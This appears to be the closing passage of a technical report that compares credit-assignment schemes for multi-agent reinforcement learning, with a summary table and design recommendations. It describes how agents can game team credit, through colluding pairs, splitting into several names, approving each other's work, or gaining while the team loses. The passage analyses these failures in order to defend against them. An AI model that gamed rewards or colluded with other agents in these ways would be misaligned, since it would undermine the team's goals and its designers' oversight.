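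| Scheme | One agent deviates | A group deviates | An agent splits | Credit is estimated | Motive to steer towards a worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared reward** | Safe | Safe | Every extra name adds the full return | No counterfactual to get wrong | None |
| **Difference reward** | Safe | Can gain while the team loses | Gains if all parts are needed | Null action may be rare or badly timed | Yes, in both example games |
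| **Counterfactual baseline** | Safe | No lasting gain | No average gain | Critic can reverse the credit | None |
| **Shapley value** | Can gain while the team loses | Whole team cannot gain, but part of it can take credit from the rest | Can gain at others' expense | Needs returns for many partial teams | In one of the two games |

A counterfactual baseline calculated from replays is the best starting point for a team that can replay its situations. On average it trains agents in the same direction as the shared reward, with less noise. It requires extra computation, and each replay must start before the action being evaluated. The designers must use the result only as a baseline and never add it up as reward. A learned critic needs less computation, but in the wildfire simulator it did no better than the shared reward.

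Without reliable replay, the shared reward is the safest choice when agents can coordinate. It is also the right measure when training selects whole groups, because average credit under a counterfactual baseline is always zero and so cannot be used to compare groups. However, agents learn more slowly from the shared reward, and some may stay idle, like the one Zhang and colleagues found. When Zhang and colleagues modified the training method, both agents' influence grew.

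Difference rewards suit teams whose agents cannot easily change their behaviour together, and whose training neither selects agents by total credit nor rewards them for changing how others learn. They gave the best result in the wildfire simulator. Using them requires a search for joint deviations. If the search finds a pair like A and B, the designers can remove both from the counterfactual at once, but the two agents then no longer receive separate credit.

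Shapley values make most sense when the credit is a fixed sum to divide, such as a payment to companies that supply different agents. To use them, designers must estimate how well many partial teams would perform, and they risk agents becoming self-sufficient at the team's expense. They can test whether this happens in their task by changing one agent at a time.

When one owner collects the credit for several names, the only formula that solves splitting is one with a baseline whose average is zero. The simplest remedy is to credit each owner once, using records of who started which agent. Grouping agents by the similarity of their work is a weaker substitute for those records. If the threat is agents approving each other's work, rewarding checkable evidence addresses it more directly than any of the four schemes.

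Designers may also want to change schemes during training. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a reward generally cannot be both perfectly aligned with the team and independent of the other agents' behaviour. For example, if the team return is the product of two agents' numbers, raising one number helps only when the other is positive. They recommend putting more weight on alignment as the agents approach a stable arrangement.

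The designers can follow this advice by starting with a signal that is easy to learn from and ending with the shared reward. But if the first stage leaves A and B interlocked, the shared reward will keep them that way. The designers should therefore search for joint deviations before they change the signal and, if the pair is interlocked, restart it from independent work.
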